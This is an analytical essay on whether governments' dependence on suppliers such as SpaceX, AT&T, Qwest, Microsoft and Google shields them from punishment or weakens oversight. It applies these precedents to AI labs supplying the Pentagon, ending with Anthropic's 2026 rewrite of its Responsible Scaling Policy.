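On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel over a budget bill rather than ethics, Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then carrying crews to the International Space Station. Boeing's rival capsule, Starliner, had suffered thruster failures on its first flight with astronauts and had returned without them. Musk withdrew the threat within hours.

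The administration then reviewed SpaceX's contracts to see which it could cancel. That July, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had found most of them vital to the Defense Department and NASA. SpaceX kept its business even though the president had publicly threatened it, so the large loss from replacing SpaceX seems to have stopped the government from punishing it. Eight months later, the government tried to punish Anthropic. Officials may have disliked Anthropic more, but they could also punish it more freely, because they could move most of Claude's classified work to other models in about seven months, whereas a new spacecraft for astronauts takes years to build and certify.

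The government's dependence on SpaceX protected the company's revenue during a personal feud, but it did not strengthen any limit on how the government used SpaceX's products. The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials responded by urging SpaceX's competitors to speed up work on their own rockets and spacecraft. Musk also controls xAI, so the Pentagon's use of Grok exposes it to his judgement in a second field, although Grok would be much easier to replace than Dragon.

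## Telephone companies and the security agencies

For most of the twentieth century, the US government had no substitute for AT&T. The company ran most of the country's local telephone networks and nearly all its long-distance lines, made the equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric, and did its research at Bell Laboratories. The Justice Department twice sued to break it up under antitrust law, and the Pentagon objected both times. AT&T kept Western Electric after the first suit but lost its local telephone companies after the second. In 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA) asked the telephone companies for their customers' records without a warrant, and one refused.

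### The letter AT&T wrote for the Pentagon

In 1949, the government tried to break up AT&T while entrusting it with some of its most sensitive work. The Justice Department brought its first suit in January, seeking to make AT&T sell Western Electric and license its patents to competitors. Four months later, President Truman asked AT&T to run Sandia, a laboratory that engineers nuclear weapons, and the company agreed.

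Judge Harold Greene's opinion in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982) recounts what happened next, drawing on a 1950s congressional investigation. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the case suspended. AT&T's lawyers told the attorney general that the suit was distracting executives who worked on defence projects. Lovett asked for a postponement, although the investigators found that nobody in his department had independently checked whether a trial would interfere with that work. The attorney general refused.

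AT&T had more success with the Eisenhower administration. The company's general counsel wrote in a memo that the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, told him in June 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain in writing why the department should want the suit to end. AT&T drafted its answer to look as if the department had written it. A week later, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a nearly identical letter to Brownell, warning that separating Western Electric from AT&T would "effectively disintegrate" an organisation on which critical defence projects relied.

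AT&T and the Justice Department settled in January 1956, and AT&T kept Western Electric. But the Pentagon's letter may not have been decisive. *History of Computer Communications* reports that the new head of the antitrust division had inherited 144 cases and wanted to clear as many as he could. In private meetings in 1953, the Justice Department suggested that it might stop insisting on the sale of Western Electric if AT&T gave it something to save face. The Federal Judicial Center's history of the case notes that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, also told the department that the sale was not essential. The Pentagon's dependence on AT&T probably gave officials who already wanted to settle a respectable reason to do so.

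The settlement did confine AT&T to regulated communications services, which kept it out of the computer business. It also made the company license its patents. The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer found in 2020 that the licensing produced a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but they found no effect within it, where AT&T could still shut out competitors. The settlement left AT&T intact and did some good, but it didn't fix the problem that had prompted the suit.

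### The break-up the Pentagon failed to stop

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974, accusing it of using its control of local networks to keep competitors out of long-distance service and telephone equipment. The trial began in January 1981. In February Caspar Weinberger, the new defence secretary, urged the attorney general not to accept any break-up that would disrupt the network, and in April his deputy asked the Justice Department to drop the case.

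The military had reason to worry. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), an Army colonel's study for the National Defense University, explains that AT&T designed, installed, rerouted and repaired circuits from end to end. The Strategic Air Command used such circuits to connect its headquarters to every base where bomber and missile crews waited for orders to launch. If several companies each owned part of a circuit, the command might have to find out which one was responsible for a fault before anyone could repair it.

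William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division, said he did "not intend to fold up my tent and go away" because the Pentagon was concerned. In June the Pentagon sent him a study predicting that a break-up would have "a lethal long-term effect" on the country's ability to rely on its telephone network. AT&T then offered the study as evidence in court.

In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (Greene, 1981), Greene found that the Pentagon had relied on AT&T for almost all of the study's technical content and had made no serious effort to check it. AT&T was also the only company that saw the draft and could suggest revisions. Greene accepted that the Pentagon sincerely opposed a break-up and had done so since at least 1956. He admitted the study as evidence but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent one.

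In both cases, AT&T had helped the government estimate how much it would lose if AT&T were broken up. A supplier facing a penalty gains by exaggerating that loss, and AT&T had raised false alarms before. It had insisted that customers connect competitors' equipment to the network only through a protective device. When the FCC replaced the devices with a certification scheme, the network kept working, and AT&T could not show at the trial that the change had done any harm. Officials who want to know how much they need an AI model should therefore be careful about relying on the lab's own estimate.

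In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, which held about three-quarters of its assets. It kept its long-distance lines, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and the government lifted most of the restrictions from 1956. In *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*, Charles Brown, AT&T's chairman, later called the break-up "the least worst" of the company's alternatives.

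The military still depended on AT&T in 1982, but it had less influence over the outcome. The case had already gone to trial, and in September 1981 Greene had refused to dismiss it, so AT&T had to consider what he might order if it lost. The attorney general and his deputy had recused themselves because of past ties to the company, which left the case to Baxter. President Reagan could have overruled him but didn't. AT&T also had competitors such as MCI, which wanted the government to win, and the country was not at war.

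The courts had also become harder to bypass. In 1956 a judge had approved the settlement after a hearing with a six-page transcript. In 1974 Congress passed the Tunney Act, which requires a judge to decide whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. The Justice Department and AT&T argued that the act did not apply to their agreement. Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous", took comments from more than 600 people and organisations, and made the two sides change several terms.

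The Pentagon's support helped AT&T delay a break-up for about 25 years but could not prevent it. The delay mattered, since Greene called the 1956 remedy "patently inadequate" and many of the practices he heard about came later. Still, AT&T kept Western Electric, which the Pentagon had defended in 1953. Greene agreed with that outcome, but mainly because selling Western Electric would not have stopped AT&T from obstructing its long-distance competitors, and because separating Bell Laboratories from the rest of the company might have harmed its research.

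### How the military kept a coordinated network

Breaking up AT&T left the military with the same telephone lines but without a single company to manage them, and the government could partly make up for that loss. Suppose the break-up would benefit the public by 20 units but harm the military by 30 through lost coordination. A government that weighed both would leave AT&T alone. If new arrangements could reduce the military's loss to 10, it would break up the company.

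The settlement required the former Bell companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The Pentagon complained that the settlement gave this office no staff, money or clear authority. Greene considered these concerns legitimate and kept the power to review AT&T's plans. Weinberger also pressed Brown for details. According to Bolling, AT&T told the Pentagon in November 1982 that it and the local companies would do whatever the government wanted "if reasonably possible", with payment for extraordinary expenses.

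In September 1982 Reagan had also issued an order (Reagan Library) creating the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, with no more than 30 members appointed by the president. The break-up of AT&T was among the reasons for its creation, according to a review by the committee (2004). The committee also reviewed a plan for companies and agencies to work together to restore communications in an emergency, and in 1984 Reagan set up a national coordinating centre for this purpose. By February 2008, 44 companies and 24 agencies relied on the centre, according to the committee's history of it. In November 2024 the committee still consisted of up to 30 senior executives, according to a fact sheet from CISA (2024), the federal cybersecurity agency.

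The lethal effect the Pentagon predicted never came, and the military went on using commercial networks for decades. But coordination required military staff to take over work that AT&T had done for them, and the committee gave telephone executives a formal way to advise the president on rules that affected their own companies.

### Qwest's refusal

AT&T had been helping the government with surveillance since long before 2001, and the government had tried to keep the details secret. In 1976 a House subcommittee demanded AT&T's records of this work. President Gerald Ford's papers, held by the Ford Library, show that officials feared the records would reveal the addresses and telephone numbers of people under warrantless surveillance. The administration sued to stop AT&T from handing over the records, as Judge Oliver Gasch explained in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1976).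 The lawsuit was meant to protect the surveillance rather than the company, but it also kept AT&T's role from Congress.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some international communications and collect records of Americans' calls without court orders. AT&T cooperated, and Mark Klein, a former technician there, later described a room in one of the company's San Francisco buildings that received a copy of internet traffic passing through the building. In documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA praised AT&T's "extreme willingness to help".

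Qwest, which served about 14 million customers in 14 mostly western states, refused. Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive, asked whether the NSA had a warrant or other legal authority for the request, according to a 2006 statement by his lawyer. When Nacchio learned that the agency had none and didn't want to seek any, he concluded that handing over the records would break privacy law. His successor kept refusing.

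Qwest's refusal protected its own customers to some extent, but the NSA went ahead without the company. According to a draft report by the agency's inspector general, which Snowden also leaked, just three companies gave it access to about 81 per cent of calls between the United States and other countries. The NSA already had AT&T, whereas Ukraine had no comparable network to use when Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink to the waters off Crimea. A use limit that only one supplier imposes does little if the others allow that use, as the Pentagon's experience with Anthropic's competitors also suggests.

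In court papers that became public in 2007, Nacchio claimed that he had refused an improper NSA request in February 2001, months before the attacks, and that the government had punished Qwest by denying it a share of a large agency contract called Groundbreaker. He had a strong motive to make this claim, because prosecutors had charged him with selling about $101 million of Qwest shares while he knew that the company would miss its revenue targets. The prospect of secret government contracts would have helped explain his optimism. The jury never heard this argument and convicted him on 19 of the 42 counts, which covered $52 million of the sales. The government kept most of the relevant records classified, so outsiders could not determine whether his claim was true.

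Even if the NSA did retaliate against Qwest, the rest of the government did not. In March 2007 the General Services Administration chose Qwest, along with AT&T and Verizon, for a major programme to supply federal agencies with telephone and data services. Qwest had refused quietly, and the public learned of it more than four years later, whereas Anthropic announced its refusal while still negotiating.

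### Immunity for the companies that agreed

The companies that helped the NSA also took a risk, because federal law let customers sue them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued AT&T in San Francisco in January 2006 (*Hepting v. AT&T*), a few weeks after The New York Times revealed the wiretapping. Dozens of similar lawsuits followed, and the government tried to end them by arguing that a trial would expose state secrets.

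Judges disagreed about the state-secrets argument. In July 2006 Judge Vaughn Walker let *Hepting* continue, largely because officials had already admitted so much about the wiretapping. Five days later Judge Matthew Kennelly accepted the argument in *Terkel v. AT&T Corp*, a suit over call records, and dismissed the claims because the government had never confirmed or denied that the company was supplying such records.

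The government needed the companies for secret work, and the secrecy also kept outsiders, including regulators, from finding out whether the companies had broken the law. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked Rhode Island's utilities regulator to investigate, AT&T (2006) replied that examining the matter was neither appropriate "nor even possible", given the government's concerns about national security. The FCC had already declined to investigate for much the same reason. Elsewhere, the federal government sued state officials who demanded answers from the companies (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

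In July 2008 Congress ended the uncertainty by giving the companies retroactive immunity in the FISA Amendments Act. A court had to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written assurance that the president had authorised the programme and that it was lawful. The judge could check whether substantial evidence supported the certificate, but not whether the surveillance had been legal.

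The Senate Intelligence Committee gave two reasons for supporting immunity in its report of October 2007. One was fairness, because the companies had received letters assuring them that the president had authorised the work and, in almost every case, that the attorney general had found it lawful. The other was the government's dependence on the companies. The committee worried that if they did not get immunity, companies might be unwilling to cooperate in future without going to court first, and that the resulting loss of intelligence would endanger the country. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, had also warned that the lawsuits could bankrupt the companies.

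Legislators cited the government's dependence in writing as a reason to protect the companies, which is unusually direct evidence that dependence can shield a supplier. But Congress could have protected the companies without ending the cases. Senators Arlen Specter and Sheldon Whitehouse proposed making the government the defendant in the companies' place, so that the courts could still rule on the surveillance. The Senate rejected the proposal. As opponents of immunity pointed out, the law already protected a company that had received a proper certificate from the attorney general, so a company needed new protection mainly if it had agreed to help without one.

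Walker dismissed *Hepting* in June 2009 because of the new law. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012. AT&T customers had also sued the government in 2008, in *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, but the courts dismissed that case too after years of argument over state secrets.

Immunity also gave companies less reason to ask for legal authority, as Qwest had. Nacchio asked partly because handing over the records might expose his company to penalties, and executives worry less about penalties if they expect Congress to grant them immunity. An AI lab whose model helps an agency search Americans' data might expect similar treatment, although a single act of Congress, passed after a terrorist attack, is limited evidence of what legislators would do next time.

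Under the 2008 act, a company that receives an order for foreign intelligence surveillance must comply or challenge the order's legality in a secret court. It can no longer simply turn the government down as Qwest did. Yahoo had already challenged an order under a temporary law passed in 2007, and lost after the government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day.

### Salt Typhoon

In 2024 American officials discovered that hackers working for China had broken into the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other telephone companies. The campaign, known as Salt Typhoon, lasted several years and reached nearly all the country's major carriers, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026). The hackers obtained call records, listened to some calls by senior politicians, and got into systems that the companies used for court-ordered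 wiretaps. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 had required carriers to make their networks easy for investigators to tap, so the government's reliance on the carriers had helped create one of the hackers' targets.

In January 2025, days before Trump took office, the FCC ruled that the 1994 act also required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It proposed making them certify every year that they had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks. Carriers would still have mostly assessed their own security, without outside engineers like those at the British centre that examined Huawei's equipment.

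The FCC voted two to one in November 2025 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Its new chairman, Brendan Carr, argued that the ruling had misread the law and that the carriers had voluntarily agreed to improve security, for instance by fixing known flaws faster and sharing more information about threats. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, thought voluntary promises were not enough.

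Dependence is a poor explanation for this reversal, because the government needed the carriers as much in January as in November. Officials also could have kept the security rule without risking a loss of service. More likely causes are the change of administration, the new commissioners' dislike of regulation, and lobbying by the industry's trade associations, which had asked the FCC to reconsider.

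The public also knows little about how well the voluntary promises are working. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of an independent board that was investigating the hacks. In early 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell said AT&T and Verizon had blocked the release of outside assessments of their security. Officials who never see such assessments have to rely on the companies' own claims that their networks are safe.

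The FCC has since adopted narrower rules. In June 2026 it required participants in the emergency alert systems to take basic precautions such as strong passwords, prompt security updates and firewalls, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). It also updated its licensing rules for undersea cables, exempting some operators from strict national security reviews if they certify that they meet high security standards.

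Regulators have struggled to control even companies that the government does not want to use. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a House investigation found three Chinese state-owned companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon. The government had no reason to protect these companies, so weak enforcement must have causes besides dependence, such as regulators not knowing which companies are connected to which networks.

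Congress is also considering a voluntary approach. On 24 September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to set up a working group of companies, suppliers and officials that would write recommended security practices. Starks (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* and DiMolfetta in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* both describe the practices as voluntary. Companies could also apply for an optional certificate. Warner called Salt Typhoon the worst telecommunications hack in the country's history, but his bill would not legally require carriers to follow the recommended practices.

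## Cloud providers and their government customers

Cloud computing is probably the closest commercial precedent for AI models. A government owns the fighter jets it buys, but it rents cloud services and relies on the supplier to run them every day, and the supplier can change the software or close the account. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon resembles this more than Anthropic's did, since Anthropic could not access Claude Gov after delivery. Cloud companies have dealt with governments for long enough to test whether dependence strengthens or weakens a supplier's commitments. Microsoft failed to secure services that federal agencies relied on, and Google and Microsoft have both withdrawn from military work.

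### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. All the accounts were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a digital pass called a token and signs it with a secret key to prove that it is genuine. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021, but that year the company stopped replacing keys by hand after an outage, and it had not finished building an automatic system. A separate flaw let the consumer key open business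 and government accounts too, so the hackers could get into almost any Exchange Online account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the hack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board, set up by the Department of Homeland Security to investigate major hacks, found that other large cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. It also criticised what Microsoft told its customers. In September 2023 the company published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, then found it had no evidence for it. Microsoft admitted the error to the board in November but corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions, so until then customers were judging the service's safety on a mistaken explanation.

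For an AI lab, this would count as breaking a development commitment. In 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted, and the board thought the company had drifted from that principle.

State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the hack. They had written their own alert using a log of who had opened which emails. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a premium licence. The British victims didn't have the log, which made it harder for Britain's cybersecurity agency to check what Microsoft was saying. A government's ability to monitor its supplier therefore depended partly on how much it paid.

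### What followed for Microsoft's federal business

The board could only make recommendations. It wanted Microsoft's leaders to publish a reform plan with deadlines and to consider delaying new features until security had improved. It also wanted the cybersecurity agency CISA to check every year which protections the big cloud companies were using and to name any company that refused to answer. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

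Meanwhile the Pentagon was planning to buy more from Microsoft. Six weeks after the report came out, Axios published a draft memo that would have made parts of the department upgrade to Microsoft's most expensive office licence, largely for its security features. Senators Schmitt, a Republican, and Wyden, a Democrat, wrote to the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, that the department was "doubling down on a failed strategy" of depending on Microsoft (Schmitt and Wyden, 2024). They warned that an enemy might need to breach only one company to reach the department's data, and objected to Microsoft charging extra for security.

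If a supplier charges for security, its own failures can give customers a reason to spend more with it. ProPublica reports that after an earlier breach, in which Russian hackers stole data from several agencies, Microsoft pledged $150 million in free technical services to improve the government's security. Senator Ron Wyden, meanwhile, urged officials to reconsider their dependence on the company before awarding it more contracts. Although the help was free, making Microsoft products more secure also gives agencies more reason to keep them.

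Microsoft still does a very large amount of business with the federal government. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) agreed government-wide discounts with Microsoft, which GSA said could save $3.1 billion in the first year (GSA 2025). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a five-year agreement for Microsoft software worth about $9.7 billion (Department of War, *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom*). By then the Pentagon had moved from a plan for one cloud supplier to contracts with four, but its staff still wrote most of their emails and documents in Microsoft's software.

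These deals are weaker evidence of leniency than their size suggests. The $9.7 billion agreement, with Dell as the reseller, mostly gathers existing licences into one contract. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract* reports that officials expected it to save an estimated $422 million a year. A department that already used Microsoft everywhere could have signed it just to save money. Still, the government has announced no fine over the 2023 hack, although a fine would not have interrupted anyone's email.

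The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the review board's members in January 2025, during the Salt Typhoon investigation. It dismissed the members of all its other advisory committees at the same time, so there is little reason to think it was protecting Microsoft. But the decision removed the outside experts best placed to check whether the company had reformed.

### Authorising a cloud that agencies already used

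The best documentary evidence that dependence can weaken oversight comes from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which reviews the security of cloud services for federal agencies. In March 2026, ProPublica used FedRAMP's internal records to describe how the programme approved GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data.

The Justice Department did its own review of GCC High and began using it in early 2020. FedRAMP started its review that April. Its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the software encrypted data as it moved between servers, which they said Amazon and Google routinely provided. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers asked to start with email alone. They never received a diagram they considered adequate. In October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim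 director, Brian Conrad, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

By then GCC High was hard to give up, because FedRAMP lets agencies use a service while it is under review and the product had spread to other agencies and to defence contractors. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the talks, asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, the department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sat beside him and criticised FedRAMP's work. Pentagon officials also called to ask about the delay, since some contractors feared losing their contracts for using an unauthorised product.

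A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. The team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and found basic problems, including with how quickly Microsoft fixed known weaknesses. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". But the team also warned in its summary that refusing authorisation "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP authorised the product on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks.

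Existing use influenced the decision, since the reviewers gave it as a reason in writing, but it was not the only influence. ProPublica later also blamed FedRAMP's lack of resources. Rogers had a personal stake, because she had approved GCC High and would have been blamed for a serious hack. The reviewers may also have been right that a conditional authorisation was better than a refusal, if agencies would have kept using the product either way. But somebody has to enforce the conditions, and the Trump administration has since cut FedRAMP to about two dozen staff, who concentrate on issuing new authorisations.

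Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and met the conditions, that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, and that it had never received the second team's criticisms. Kratos, which Microsoft paid to assess the product, denied that it would ever approve something it could not fully vet. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025 and says the hire had nothing to do with her decisions. The missing standard may explain some of the early confusion, but it doesn't explain why a new team, which had set the diagrams aside, also lacked confidence in the product.

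The earlier comparison weighed the public's gain from excluding a supplier, B, against the government's loss, S. This case shows that S can grow the longer agencies use a product. Suppose B is 20 for a risky product and each year of use adds 6 to S. After one year S is 6, so a reviewer who weighs both refuses the product. After four years S is 24, so the same reviewer approves it, despite having learned nothing reassuring about it. This can happen without any threat from the supplier. Microsoft may not have been stalling on purpose, since Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales, but the delay still made the product harder to refuse.

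### Engineers in China

For about a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents, so Microsoft had Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervise the engineers. In July 2025 ProPublica revealed the arrangement and reported that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to check the engineers' work.

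Microsoft maintained that it had told the government about the escorts and that the government had approved them. ProPublica obtained the 125-page security plan Microsoft had submitted that February. In it, Microsoft wrote that escorts would accompany "non-screened personnel" but didn't mention that some of these people were foreigners working abroad. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. Sherman, who had by then left the department, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question". Senior officials can't be lenient about a practice they have never heard of, so ignorance explains why the practice continued in the years before the article better than dependence does.

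Dependence may have influenced what officials did once they knew. In August Hegseth announced a "letter of concern" over a breach of trust, an outside audit, and an investigation into whether the engineers had tampered with any code. ProPublica noted that such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead to termination if the supplier does not fix the problem. The Pentagon kept the supplier and dealt with the risk through new rules. In September it banned its IT suppliers from using staff in China and required them to keep records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, ProPublica reported.

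The government gave Microsoft a warning after it let engineers in China work on military systems. Six months later, it banned Anthropic after the company openly insisted on two limits. Microsoft was much harder to replace, so its lighter treatment fits the claim that dependence shields a supplier. But Microsoft stopped using the engineers within days of the first article about them, while Anthropic kept its limits. The government could therefore have treated Microsoft more leniently because it complied.

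### Google leaves Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven to use software to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, and it hired Google to help. When Google's role became widely known in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter demanding that the company leave, and around a dozen resigned. Google replied that its software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. But in June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later Google published principles that ruled out building weapons, but said it would continue other work with the military.

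Google's refusal changed which company did the work but didn't end the project. The Pentagon had alternatives, and Google gave it most of a year to find them. Palantir took over much of the work, and the project grew into the Maven Smart System, which the military later used, with Claude inside it, to choose targets in Iran.

Google's 2018 refusal also didn't last. Google dropped its pledge against weapons in February 2025, and the following year it accepted use for "all lawful purposes" in its classified agreement with the Pentagon. The refusal had depended on employees Google did not want to lose, not on the Pentagon's need for Google, and those employees' influence evidently faded.

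### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The unit had allegedly collected them through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired a law firm to investigate.

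The investigators did not look at the recordings, because Microsoft promises not to read its customers' data. They worked from the company's own records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself. Anthropic would have had much the same difficulty finding out how the military used Claude Gov.

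The surveillance probably did not end. Up to 8,000 terabytes of recordings left the Netherlands in early August, within days of the article and about seven weeks before Microsoft acted, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to a request for comment, so it isn't clear whether the recordings went there. Stored recordings are easier to move than software built around one AI model, because the software would have to be rewritten for a new supplier.

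Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the ministry. *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account of the affair, lists software, cloud services and AI translation among the products the company still supplies. Microsoft also promises there to improve its checks before signing national security contracts. Campaigners complained that Microsoft had disabled only a small part of what it sold to the Israeli military (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Amnesty International welcomed the decision but wanted the company to review its other contracts too, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*.

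A commentary in Lawfare argues that such "kill switches" give technology companies a new practical ability to regulate state surveillance. Microsoft showed that a cloud company can turn off services to an intelligence agency, and the loss of its AI tools may have made the recordings harder to search for a while. But the unit could apparently get a similar service elsewhere, so Microsoft's refusal mainly ended the use of its own products. That still matters to a company that doesn't want to take part, and to employees who object.

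### The contract that rules out refusal

In 2021 Israel awarded Google and Amazon Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud services to its government, including the military. In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, citing leaked Israeli documents, that the companies may not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. A company that suspended or restricted service would face financial penalties and legal action. Israeli officials had reportedly wanted these terms because they expected employees or shareholders to press the companies to withdraw.

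The documents also reportedly require the companies to warn Israel secretly if a foreign court makes them hand over Israeli data and forbids them to disclose the handover. A company would send the warning by paying Israel a sum in shekels that matched the foreign country's telephone code. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, and Amazon denied having any process for getting around confidential court orders. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it made companies break the law was baseless.

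Google has said that Nimbus is not meant for highly sensitive or classified military work involving weapons or intelligence, and that its usual policies apply to the contract. The claim about its policies is hard to reconcile with the reported terms, but the full contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

Israel had hired both companies, so it had an alternative to each, though both had reportedly accepted the same restriction. Neither has withdrawn, so no disputed activity has ended. Google employees protested against Nimbus much as others had against Maven, but in April 2024 the company fired about 50 of them after sit-ins at its offices. The contract may have made Google more resistant to the protesters' demands, since leaving would now be costly. But Google had also become more interested in military work since 2018, so it might have refused them anyway.

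Microsoft also competed for Nimbus, and the Guardian reported that its bid suffered because it would not accept some of Israel's demands. Microsoft describes its dealings with the Israeli defence ministry as a "standard commercial relationship" under its normal terms, which let it cut off Unit 8200. If the unit did move its recordings to Amazon, its new supplier had reportedly promised not to refuse it service.

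Israel was guarding against what economists call the *hold-up problem*, in which one side commits itself to a relationship and the other then uses that commitment to demand better terms. The usual solution is to agree the terms before making the commitment. Suppose a government is choosing between two equally good cloud companies and has not yet moved any data. Its replacement loss, S, is zero, so neither company can insist on a use limit. Five years later, S might be 30, and the supplier could insist on any limit that harms the government by less than 30. A government that foresees this can demand, while S is still zero, that bidders give up the right to impose limits. A bidder that refuses loses the work to one that agrees.

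After that, the supplier gains little leverage however dependent the government becomes. It can still switch off the service, but it would have to pay a penalty. The protection depends on that penalty, so a supplier that cared enough, or faced a large enough boycott, might still leave.

Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract works in much the same way. It came too late to prevent Anthropic's limits, which were already in force, but before the military had built anything important around OpenAI's models.

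## Oversight of AI labs since they became government suppliers

An "any lawful use" clause governs what officials may do with a model, not the lab's promises about testing and securing that model. Several labs have loosened or neglected such promises since they began selling to the military. Over the same period, state attorneys general and one federal agency have investigated or sued labs. The timing alone can't show that dependence caused any of this, because the labs were also competing with each other and lobbying hard while they won government contracts.

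### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed dangerous abilities a model might develop, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and release if a model was about to gain one of these abilities before the safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research group GovAI.

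On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It also dropped its promise to protect future models against theft by foreign governments, and now only recommends this protection to the whole industry. It no longer promises that, once a model can do the work of its most junior researchers, it will make a written case that the risks are acceptable. It kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It replaced the old promises with a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals that it describes as non-binding.

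Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Longer studies hadn't shown that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that federal action on safety had been slow and that one company might be unable to build some of the stricter safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). Williams and Freund add that, according to Anthropic, the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

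The promise had been weaker than it looked. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024 it could do so whenever a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, but they still worry about the change, because a lab that openly broke such a promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

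### Whether the Pentagon was the cause

Anthropic published the new policy on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked them, and Gizmodo found it "hard not to read the change in that light". Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the two events were unrelated.

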